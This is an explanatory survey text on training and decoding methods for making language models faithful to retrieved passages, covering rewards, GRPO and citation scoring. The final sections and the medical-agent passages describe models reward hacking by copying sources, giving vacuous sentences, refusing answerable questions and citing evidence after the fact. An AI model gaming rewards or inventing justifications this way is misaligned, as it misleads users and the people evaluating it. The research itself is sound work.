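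| 8B without reasoning, PRGB | 74.1 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| 8B without reasoning, MuSiQue | 60.2 | 64.3 | 64.4 | 65.2 |
| 30B with reasoning, PRGB | 84.5 | 85.9 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| 30B with reasoning, MuSiQue | 64.9 | 70.6 | 72.7 | 73.9 |
| 30B without reasoning, PRGB | 73.8 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| 30B without reasoning, MuSiQue | 63.4 | 66.2 | 69.0 | 70.5 |

The combined reward beat the correctness reward in every row, by 0.9 to 4.3 points. The contribution reward alone was less consistent. In a separate comparison, multiplying the rewards scored higher than adding them on a group of question-answering tests (83.7 against 82.7) but lower on PRGB (79.3 against 80.0).

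The models' accuracy without documents stayed about the same during training, so they seem to have learned to use documents without losing what they had memorized. However, the reward measures how much an answer depends on the documents, not whether the documents support it, so an answer that misstates a document can still earn a high reward. Document numbers also earned high rewards, since a model is unlikely to write "Document 3" when that document is missing.

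### Contrasts during decoding

The same difference can steer a model as it writes, without any training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model with and without the passage at every token and combine the two scores for each possible token w:

score(w) = (1 + α) s(w | q, e) − α s(w | q)

*Context-aware decoding* adjusts the model's scores before the model turns them into probabilities. With α = 1, this is equivalent to squaring each token's probability given the passage, dividing by its probability without the passage, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

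Suppose that, without a passage, a model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.95, "The Ottoman Empire" 0.005 and "Taiwan" 0.001. Treating each country as one token and ignoring other answers, the contrast has these effects:

| Passage | Answer | Probability with passage | After the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited to say Taiwan | Taiwan | 0.40 | More than 0.99 |
| Edited to say Taiwan | Germany | 0.55 | Less than 0.01 |
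| Original | Germany | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Original | The Ottoman Empire | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The contrast corrects the answer for the edited passage. But for the original passage, it replaces a true, supported answer with a false one, because "Germany" was already so probable that the passage could hardly raise its probability.

Shi and colleagues found large gains for models that had not been trained to follow instructions. On counterfactual passages, the accuracy of LLaMA with 30 billion parameters rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters improved less, from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy on the unedited passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. They attribute the fall to FLAN-T5's earlier training on that dataset, which fits the example above.

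Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, show that contrasting predictions made with and without a passage can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In their example, the passage says that Michael Gambon took over as Dumbledore after the first actor died. Asked who played the part after the first actor, a model answered "Michael Gambon" with ordinary decoding but "Richard Harris", the first actor, with the contrast. Their method uses the prediction made without the passage when the model is confident in it and the passage barely changes it. This protects correct answers, but it can also preserve wrong or unsupported answers that the passage leaves unchanged.

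Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, tested context-aware decoding on six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It raised the average score by 7.8 points on counterfactual passages and lowered it by 2.1 on ordinary ones. The 2.1-point loss combines a 3.4-point loss from cases where the model's answer under ordinary decoding appeared in the passage and a 1.3-point gain from the other cases. The losses were greater when the model was already confident without the passage. In one example, the passage mentions a basketball team's "two longest winning streaks" and says that the longest was 111 games. When a model was asked how many games in a row the team had won, context-aware decoding changed its answer from "111" to "two".

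One remedy is to apply the contrast only when the ordinary answer doesn't appear in the passage. With context-aware decoding as the only correction, this gained 8.0 points on counterfactual passages and 1.3 on ordinary ones. The full method, which tries a second kind of contrast and can reject remembered answers, gained 12.5 and 2.3. Checking for matching words also identified remembered answers far more reliably than an entailment model did. But "two" also appears in the basketball passage, so this check would have accepted it if the model had given that answer first. Long answers would need a better test of support.

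*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) also observes that existing methods of this kind always favour the passage, and proposes adjusting the contrast to the conflict. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, instead split the contrast into two parts. The first replaces the passage with an unrelated passage, and the second replaces the instruction to use the passage with one to ignore it. Changing the instruction mainly affects answers that conflict with memory, so they could give the second part more weight with less risk to ordinary answers.

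This method gained 7.2 points on counterfactual passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. It turned 3.7% of correct answers on ordinary passages into errors, compared with 7.1% for context-aware decoding, but took about three times as long as ordinary decoding. The study shares its lead author and some baseline results with *Accept or Repair*, so it doesn't independently confirm the damage from context-aware decoding.

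## Training with rewards

Most of the methods so far train on answers that exist before training begins. Reinforcement learning instead rewards answers the model writes during training, and the reward can depend directly on whether the source supports the answer. Unlike any likelihood loss, such a reward can score "An adult ticket costs 8 euros" as highly as the reference answer "Adults pay 8 euros".

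The aim is to maximise the average reward over answers sampled from the model:

J = E[R(y)], with y drawn from p(y | q, e)

The *policy gradient* gives the direction in which to change the weights:

∇J = E[(R(y) − b) ∇ log p(y | q, e)]

Here ∇ log p is the change that makes answer y more probable. Unlike likelihood training, which makes that change for the reference answer, reward training makes it for the model's own answers. The change is proportional to how far each answer's reward is above a baseline b, usually the average reward, so answers with rewards below the baseline become less probable. Reward training also avoids the mismatch that teacher forcing creates, because the model always continues from its own text.

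### Comparing four answers

Older methods train a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO, which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, instead samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with one another. The *advantage* of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model samples four answers to the question about 1917, with the passage that wrongly mentions the Ottoman Empire. One possible reward gives 1 point for matching the reference, and another gives 1 point if the passage supports the answer:

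| Sampled answer | Match reward | Advantage | Support reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Austria-Hungary | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| The Ottoman Empire | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Japan | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

With the match reward, the four answers have a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so "Germany" gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or 1.73. The support reward gives "The Ottoman Empire" the same reward as "Germany", because the passage states both. If all four answers get the same reward, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

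GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it. The full objective also limits how far the model can move:

average of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β KL(p ‖ p₀)

The ratio ρᵢ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. If ε is 0.2, an answer with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%. The last term keeps the model close to its starting point, p₀.

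### Rewards from human preferences

GopherCite, a 2022 DeepMind model that quotes sources, learned from human judgments. Menick and colleagues started from a language model with 280 billion parameters and gave it pages from Google Search. They showed raters a question and two responses, each with an answer and a quotation. Raters marked an answer *plausible* if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and *supported* if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the response they preferred. Menick and colleagues trained a smaller model, the reward model, on about 33,000 rated pairs to predict these choices.

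The reward model had two uses. It supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, and it could also pick the best of many sampled responses without any further training. The table shows how often raters found the response both plausible and supported:

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one response | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one response | 60.9% | 46.3% |
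| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Reinforcement learning added about 10 points when the model wrote a single response. But GopherCite's best result on Natural Questions, 80%, came from the supervised model with the reward model choosing among its responses. Menick and colleagues suggest this happened because reinforcement learning made the responses less varied, giving the reward model less variety to choose from, and because it trained the model mostly on ELI5 questions. Each test had only about 120 questions, so the differences between the last two rows are uncertain.

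GopherCite also used the reward model's score to abstain, replacing its response with "I don't know" if the score fell below a threshold. When it answered about 70% of the questions, raters approved of more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5.

GopherCite writes the answer first and the quotation second:

P(answer, quote | q, e) = P(answer | q, e) × P(quote | answer, q, e)

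The model can therefore recall an answer and then look for a sentence that agrees with it. The reward doesn't discourage this, because raters judge only whether the quotation supports the answer. The reward model also received only the question, answer and quotation, so it could not penalise a quotation that the next paragraph of the page contradicts.

On TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's responses plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quotation encourages such answers. Few web pages state that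 Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a model that has to quote a source will have trouble supporting the true answer.

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) also learned from human preferences and cited web pages. It wrote its own search queries and collected several quotations before answering, whereas GopherCite passed the user's question straight to the search engine. In WebGPT too, choosing among samples worked better with the supervised model than with the one trained with reinforcement learning.

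### Matching the reference

Human ratings are expensive, so many developers reward the model for matching the reference answer. If only one answer earns a point, the average reward is simply the probability of that answer, y*, and the gradient is

∇p(y* | q, e) = p(y* | q, e) ∇ log p(y* | q, e)

The right-hand side is the likelihood gradient multiplied by the probability of the reference. In the earlier example, "Germany" had a probability of 0.60, so on average the match reward changes every country's score by 0.6 times as much as likelihood training does. For "Germany" itself, the change is +0.24 instead of +0.40. Both objectives favor the same answer, and neither depends on whether the passage supports the others.

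The multiplier does matter for answers the model doesn't know. If the model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.0001, likelihood training raises the answer's score by almost 1, but the match reward raises it by only 0.0001. The model almost never samples the answer, so it gets almost no practice at stating it. Training with the match reward therefore avoids some of the harm of training on unknown answers, but it can't teach a model to read an unfamiliar answer from a passage unless the model sometimes succeeds already.

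For longer responses, the match reward constrains the model less than the likelihood loss does. The loss compares every sentence with the reference, while a match reward typically scores only the final answer, so the model can write any reasoning and attach any citations as long as that answer is correct.

Pham and colleagues, whose judges labelled reasoning steps in the GRACE benchmark, tested the effect on Qwen3 models of three sizes. They used GRPO with two rewards. One was F1, the word overlap between the final answer and the reference. The other added a score from a model they had trained to judge whether each reasoning step followed from the supplied text. The table gives F1 on questions that require facts from several passages, and the average faithfulness of the reasoning steps according to a Qwen judge:

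| Model size | F1: before → F1 reward → both rewards | Faithfulness: before → F1 reward → both rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.7 → 39.1 → 40.1 | 67.7 → 63.6 → 74.6 |
| 4 billion | 49.1 → 53.8 → 55.2 | 77.3 → 77.7 → 78.7 |
| 8 billion | 53.2 → 60.2 → 63.5 | 78.3 → 76.1 → 79.1 |

With the F1 reward alone, answers improved at every model size, but reasoning became less faithful in the smallest and largest models. The pattern also held with a second judge, from the Gemma family. Adding the step score reversed the decline and also slightly improved the answers. The gain in faithfulness may be somewhat inflated, because the Qwen judge had also helped label the data used to train the step scorer.

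The decline was larger when the model also had to find its own evidence. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to search medical sources, summarise the evidence with citations and answer exam questions. After supervised fine-tuning, its accuracy was 69.6%, and 16.5% of its claims lacked a citation or cited something that didn't support them. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers raised accuracy to 74.6%, but nearly doubled the share of such claims, to 31.8%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model was answering from memory and filling in the justification afterwards. They give the example of an agent that recommends the right drug but cites a trial as evidence that it prevents 38% of cardiovascular events, when the trial found 14%.

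Correctness rewards don't always have this effect. In *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026), models diagnosed heart disease from hospital records and explained their reasoning. A reward for correct diagnoses and valid formatting raised the support score of the explanations in all three models tested, by 4 to 11 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The two studies measured support differently, but the difference in tasks could also explain the results. A model can often recall the answer to an exam question, but it probably has to read a patient's record to make a diagnosis, because every record is different. If so, match rewards, like the likelihood loss, encourage reading to the extent that the model needs it to get the answer.

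A related question is whether the model uses the reasoning it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. To measure how much the answer depended on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning off after each token k and compared the resulting probability of the model's answer, pₖ, with its probability after all T tokens:

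importance = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. If the model's answer is already fixed before it starts to reason, cutting the reasoning changes nothing and the importance is zero. A second model also worked out the answer with and without the original question. If the reasoning was sufficient, including the question made no difference.

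Importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 puzzles, and sufficiency fell on 17. On puzzles where both ended up low, models trained to answer immediately did about as well as those trained to reason first, so the reasoning seems to have contributed little. Adding either measure to the reward improved both measures and left accuracy about the same. The puzzles came without passages, so the results concern whether the reasoning caused the answer, not whether evidence supports it. They are still a reason to be cautious about treating written reasoning as proof that a model used its sources.

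### Rewarding supported sentences and citations

*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives separate rewards of 0.2 for each key fact that the response includes, each sentence supported by its own citations, and each citation that helps support its sentence. It subtracts 0.2 for each failure.

Huang and colleagues also put each score at the end of the sentence or citation it concerns, which helps training to single out a false sentence. In the museum answer from the section on metrics, the first two sentences are supported, but the third, which says adults enter free, is not. If every sentence cites the passage, the support scores are +0.2, +0.2 and −0.2. Their total is positive, so a single reward for the whole answer could make the false sentence more probable along with the others.

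They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which had first learned to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers. Besides reinforcement learning, they used *rejection sampling*, in which the model writes several continuations at each sentence, the rewards select the best, and the model then trains on the selected text with the likelihood loss. The table shows the results on ELI5:

| Training | Expected claims included | Citation recall | Citation precision |
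|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating ChatGPT | 12.0% | 49.7% | 45.7% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 51.3% | 51.1% |
| Then rejection sampling | 11.7% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Then both | 11.5% | 60.9% | 60.2% |

Rejection sampling accounted for most of the gain, so much of the benefit of the reward came from using it to select good text, as with GopherCite. On ASQA, training with both methods gave a citation precision of 76.3% with the separate scores and 69.4% with one score for the whole response.

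When Huang and colleagues dropped the citation scores and used only the correctness reward for rejection sampling on ASQA, citation recall was 49.5%, compared with 77.7% with all three rewards. The share of expected answers included was only slightly higher, at 41.3% compared with 40.2%.

The test scores came from the same automatic measures as the rewards, which probably favours the method. Rewarding support raised the share of supported sentences from 51.3% to 66.1% on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that the model had not trained on. This made the answers easier to check, but the share of true claims hardly changed, rising from 83.5% to 83.8%.

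### Getting a reward from short answers

Checking every sentence requires a reliable checker, which CANOE avoids by using questions whose answers a program can verify. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question for each. Some passages state the answer plainly, some require several steps of reasoning, some include irrelevant text, and some state an altered fact. Because of the altered facts, a model that answers from memory will often be wrong. The training set has 10,000 questions.

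The model writes its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer. The total reward is

R = R(short) + R(long) + R(format)

The short answer earns 1 point if it exactly matches the expected one, and the format earns 1 point if all the parts are in place. To score the long answer, the method replaces the passage with the long answer and asks the question again. If the model gives the right short answer, the long answer earns 1 point.

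This table compares methods for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. FaithEval, like ConFiQA, contains altered facts. The retrieval column averages scores on four sets of ordinary questions with retrieved passages that may not contain the answer. The summary score is the share of responses that a checker found fully supported.

| Training | ConFiQA | FaithEval | Retrieval | Summaries | Average of 11 tests |
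|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 64.2 | 57.4 |
| Likelihood on the same questions | 70.3 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 56.4 |
| Context-DPO | 72.9 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 65.2 | 59.8 |
| CANOE | 80.9 | 74.6 | 51.7 | 74.4 | 73.6 |

Likelihood training and DPO improved results on ConFiQA but worsened them on FaithEval, while CANOE improved results on every test. The comparison with likelihood training doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the likelihood-trained model learned only from short answers, while CANOE's model also practised reasoning and writing long answers.

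When Si and colleagues removed the altered facts from the training set, the average score on the short-answer tests fell from 73.1 to 67.8. Ordinary GRPO without the long answer scored 66.6, still far above the untrained model's 51.9. A plain match reward can thus teach a model to follow passages if the questions require it. But the model trained with ordinary GRPO also lost its ability to write long answers and copied phrases from the passage instead. It scored 23.5 for writing quality, against 79.7 for the full method.

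The reward for the long answer only indirectly tests whether the source supports it. If the question is what adults pay at the museum, "Adults pay 8 euros, and the café serves lunch until three" would earn the reward even though the café detail is invented, because the model can still find the price. A model could also earn the reward with an uninformative long answer if it has memorized the short one. The altered facts make memorization less useful, but they don't stop long answers with invented details from earning the reward.

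### Adding support to the reward

EvidenceRL scores support directly and adds it to the other rewards:

R = R(format) + R(correct) + 2 × R(support)

An entailment model compares the explanation with each section of the patient's record and calculates a score for each section by subtracting the probability of contradiction from the probability of support. The method keeps only the score furthest from zero and rescales it to a 0-to-1 scale. If the imaging report gives +0.9 and the physical examination gives −0.8, only the +0.9 counts, so strong support in one section can hide a contradiction in another.

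The table gives correctness (F1 for the top three diagnoses) followed by the average support score:

| Training | Llama 3.2, 3B | Gemma 3, 4B | Gemma 3, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 / 45.3 | 44.2 / 34.3 | 46.5 / 21.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.1 / 34.8 | 39.9 / 2.1 | 33.8 / 0.3 |
| Correctness reward | 57.5 / 56.4 | 49.7 / 39.4 | 54.2 / 25.8 |
| Correctness and support rewards | 54.5 / 77.0 | 46.8 / 54.0 | 49.3 / 38.0 |

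Supervised fine-tuning on example diagnoses with explanations lowered support in all three models, almost to zero in the Gemma models. Tamo and colleagues think the models learned the form of an explanation but not how a diagnosis relates to the record. Adding the support reward to the correctness reward raised support by 12 to 21 points and lowered correctness by 3 to 5 points.

The same entailment model gave the rewards and computed these support scores. When a different entailment model did the scoring, the share of correct diagnoses that the record supported still rose for every model, but the gains were smaller, between 1.0 and 15.5 percentage points. For the smaller Gemma model, DPO on pairs chosen only for their support reached a support score of 68.9, higher than reinforcement learning did, with almost the same correctness (46.3).

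### Paying for correctness only with support

With a summed reward, a right answer earns its correctness point even if the evidence contradicts the explanation. MedAgent-R1 withholds that point. The main part of its reward is

R = R(correct) × G + λ R(support)

The gate G is 1 if every claim in the evidence summary passes the support check and 0 otherwise. A claim passes if it cites at least one retrieved document and an entailment model gives a high enough probability that it follows from a document it cites. R(support) is the average of these probabilities if every claim passes and a fixed penalty otherwise. Two smaller terms reward relevant searches and discourage unnecessary ones, because the agent chooses its own evidence and could otherwise search until something seemed to support its claim.

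| Training | Accuracy | Claims without a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Correctness reward | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Gated reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |

The gated reward removed most of the unsupported claims without lowering accuracy. A different model from the checker used in training, GPT-5.5, judged the claims in this test, so the improvement can't be only overfitting to that checker. However, the last row differs from the one above it in the gate, the added support term and both search terms, so comparing them doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

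The difference between adding and gating is easiest to see with four responses to one question. Here correctness and support are each worth 1 point, and the GRPO advantage is in brackets:

| Answer | Explanation | Correctness only | Sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Supported | 1 (+1.00) | 2 (+1.41) | 1 (+1.73) |
| Right | Unsupported | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Wrong | Supported | 0 (−1.00) | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.58) |
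| Wrong | Unsupported | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.41) | 0 (−0.58) |

Under both the sum and the gate, a right answer earns one more point if its explanation is supported. The sum also gives credit for a supported explanation when the answer is wrong, and for a right answer when the explanation is unsupported. The gate gives no credit in either case, so unlike the sum in this example, it discourages recalling an answer and inventing a justification.

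A developer can also discourage this by changing the weights in a summed reward. EvidenceRL counts support twice as much as correctness, so a wrong diagnosis with a fully supported explanation outscores a correct diagnosis that the record contradicts. MedAgent-R1's reward has the same ordering because its added support term gives credit for supported claims even when the answer is wrong. That ordering is debatable in medicine, but a reader can at least check a supported explanation and may notice that the conclusion doesn't follow.

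Gating has a disadvantage early in training. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, a fifth of its explanations are supported, and the two are independent. Only 10% of its responses then pass a pure gate. In a group of four, there is a 66% chance that none passes, and then all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the two rewards are added instead, the chance that all four totals are equal is only 9%. MedAgent-R1 reduces this problem by starting with supervised fine-tuning on supported examples and by keeping the added support term, which gives a wrong but supported response some credit.

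There is little direct evidence on which works better. In CTRL-RAG's comparison, described in the previous section, multiplying the two rewards worked better on one group of tests and adding them worked better on another. Gating seems most useful where the model already knows many of the answers, because there it can earn the reward for correctness without using the evidence. But unlike the reward in CTRL-RAG, those in EvidenceRL and MedAgent-R1 don't distinguish a supported answer that the model took from the evidence from one that it remembered.

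### Giving abstention a value

A reward that is zero unless the answer is both correct and supported gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong or unsupported answer, so it encourages guessing just as right-or-wrong grading does.

*TruthRL*, a method from 2025, uses GRPO with three levels of reward, the highest for a right answer, the lowest for a wrong one and a middle level for abstaining. With levels of 1, −1 and 0, the advantage of abstaining depends on how well the model does in its other attempts:

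| Other three answers | Advantage of "I don't know" | With no penalty for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | +1.73 | 0 |
| One right, two wrong | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| All right | −1.73 | −1.73 |

Because of the group comparison, the advantage of abstaining depends on how well the model can answer that question. Training makes abstaining more probable if the model's other answers in the group are all wrong, and less probable if they are all right. This avoids the separate test of the model's knowledge that relabelling requires. Without the penalty for wrong answers, "I don't know" never has a positive advantage.

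An abstention term has to give different scores to different answers to the same question. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, add a term for what the model knows:

R = R(correct) + U(s)

Before training, Dong and colleagues sample six answers to each question to find the state s. The state records whether any answer was right and whether all six agreed in meaning, and U(s) is a score from −2 to +2. But s depends only on the question, so U(s) adds the same amount to the reward for a right answer, a wrong one and "I don't know". In a policy gradient, the baseline cancels such a term on average. Any improvement in when the model abstains must therefore come from other parts of the method, such as the description of the model's knowledge that they add to the prompt.

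An open-book system can combine an abstention level with a gate by giving 1 point for a right answer that the evidence supports, 0 for abstaining and −1 for anything else. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being both right and supported is above 50%. The model would learn to abstain whenever the passages lack the answer, even if it could answer correctly from memory. That suits a tool for searching a company's records, but a general assistant might do better with a fourth reward level for right answers that the model labels as coming from memory.

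## How models exploit faithfulness rewards

A faithfulness reward only estimates faithfulness, and training can raise the estimate without making answers more faithful. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. One of the simplest rewards is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker accepts as supported, and a model can raise it by copying sentences from its source passages.

### Why copying raises the reward

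Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, call a sentence *copied* if at least half its words fall in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. Any other sentence is *authored*. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. If the checker accepts a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the authored ones, the reward is

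R = (n_c s_c + n_a s_a) / n

Writing ρ for n_c/n, the share of sentences that are copied, gives

R = ρ s_c + (1 − ρ) s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, R rises with ρ even when s_a stays the same. In these invented figures, the checker always accepts 95% of copied sentences:

| | Copied share, ρ | Authored sentences accepted, s_a | Reward, R |
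|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| The model copies more | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| It copies more and writes less reliably | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| It writes more reliably | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Copying more from the source raises the reward as much as cutting the error rate in the model's own sentences from 20% to 9%. The reward can therefore rise even when those sentences get worse.

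Real checkers accept copied sentences more often. On ASQA, the reward's checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. In RAGTruth, a collection of model responses, people marked errors in 12.2% of the sentences the models wrote themselves and 1.9% of the copied ones, so the gap isn't just a bias in the checker.

A sentence counts as copied if half its words match the passage, so a copied sentence can still be false. In the museum answer from the section on metrics, the false sentence "The museum opened in 1931 and adults enter free" counts as copied because the first five of its nine words come from the passage.

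### Training on the share of supported sentences

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise R using GRPO, GRPO plus one of two penalties, or DPO. The table shows the results on ASQA. A sentence is *vacuous* if the checker accepts it given only the question. For example, "The song was released" is vacuous in reply to a question about a song. The vacuous column gives the share of supported authored sentences that are vacuous, and exact match is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response.

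| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
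| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4% | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

Every method raised the reward and lowered exact match. Plain GRPO raised the reward from 87.1% to 98.9%, but exact match fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. Copying nearly doubled, and answers shrank from 74 words to 14. After training, 81% of answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying alone can't explain the whole rise in reward, because at the untrained model's rates a fully copied answer would score about 96%. The model probably also learned to answer with a single safe copied sentence.

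Llama 3.1 8B learned a different shortcut under plain GRPO. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." The reward reached 99.8%, while exact match fell to 0.5%.

The KL penalty held copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. The penalty discourages large changes without altering which answers the reward favours. With penalty weight β, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

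p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability. Suppose two answers were equally probable before training and one has a reward 0.1 higher. With β = 0.04, as in this experiment, the ideal model makes that answer about 12 times as probable as the other, even if it scores higher only because it says less.

The copy penalty subtracts λc from the reward, where c is the share of words that are copied. Pham and colleagues set λ to the gap between s_c and s_a so that copying would give no advantage. The model copied much less but refused 64.5% of the questions. The checker must have accepted most of these refusals, since the reward was still 92%. Across all models and test sets, 47% of the refusals under this method were on questions that the passages at least partly answered.

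Training with DPO on pairs ranked by R increased copying even when the two answers in each pair contained almost equal amounts of copied text. The checker also seems more likely to accept sentences worded like the passage, even when they aren't exact copies. It accepted 91% of the authored sentences closest in wording to a passage sentence and 75% of the least similar ones.

### Credit for authored sentences

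GRPO makes copying harder to discourage because it gives every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. In samples from the untrained models, Pham and colleagues looked at the sentences whose probability GRPO would change. It would raise the probability of 72.0% of the copied sentences, close to the 75.5% for *grounded* sentences, meaning those that are authored, supported and not vacuous.

Their remedy, *authored-sentence credit* (ASC), gives credit only to grounded sentences:

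credit = 1 − ln(g)/ln(κ) if g is above κ, and 0 otherwise

Here g is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence, and κ is a threshold of 0.5. A grounded sentence gets a reward of 0.26 when g is 0.6 and 0.85 when g is 0.9. Copied and vacuous sentences get no reward, whatever the value of g.

The method then compares each sentence's credit with the credit of all the sentences sampled for the same question, and uses the result as the advantage for that sentence's tokens. A sentence without credit always has the lowest advantage in the group. In the museum answer, only "A ten-year-old can visit without paying" could earn credit. If the group contained only that answer's three sentences, the credited sentence would have an advantage of +1.41 and the other two would have −0.71 each.

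The next table shows average results for Qwen3.5-9B across five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. "Support for each sentence" scores each sentence separately but omits the tests for copying and vacuity.

| Training | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Length in words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 97 | 5% |
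| GRPO, KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 83 | 23% |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 29 | 80% |
| Support for each sentence | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 92 | 12% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 109 | 0.2% |

The model trained with the copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate, but it refuses four questions in five. Across four models and the five sets of questions, ASC lowered the error rate by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. The copy and vacuity tests both seem necessary. Without the copy test, copying rose above its original level, and without the vacuity test, the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

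These error rates come from a model judge that was not used in training, and human annotators found a smaller improvement. On ELI5 questions answered by Llama 3.1, they judged 33.2% of the original model's authored sentences unsupported and 24.8% of ASC's, a 25% reduction compared with 38% under the model judge. When comparing whole answers, the annotators preferred ASC's in 22 of 75 pairs and the original model's in 12, and the rest were ties. Two model judges rated the two sets of answers about equal. ASC made individual sentences more reliable, but the evidence that readers prefer its answers is weak.

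The copy test compares strings, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. ASC didn't seem to exploit this loophole, as it produced fewer near-copies than the original model in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. A more practical problem is that refusals can't earn the credit that grounded answers can. When the original model had rightly refused and ASC answered anyway, the judge usually preferred the refusal. The experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters and only one training run for each competing method.

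### When a reader wants quotations

ASC gives no credit to "The museum is open every day except Monday", although this sentence is true and answers half the question. Rewording it would not help the user, and rewording a legal clause or a drug dose could introduce a mistake.

In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) argue that models should copy more from trusted sources, because software can look up a verbatim quotation. Their method, Quote-Tuning, samples several answers to a question without giving the model any passages. It measures how many of each answer's 25-character sequences appear in Wikipedia, then uses DPO on pairs of answers to favour the one that quotes more. The two answers in each pair must be similar in length, so that the model doesn't learn to quote more just by writing longer or shorter answers.

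On Natural Questions, the quoted share of Llama 2's answers rose from 34.9% to 54.5% after training, while average length barely changed and word overlap with the references rose slightly. When asked who had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, the original model named LeBron James. Its answer listed two other players with five awards each and gave no number for James. The trained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, largely in Wikipedia's words.

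A sentence can match a short sequence in its source and still be false. For example, a model could pass a test that requires a 25-character match by quoting "The museum opened in 1931", then falsely add in the same sentence that adults enter free.

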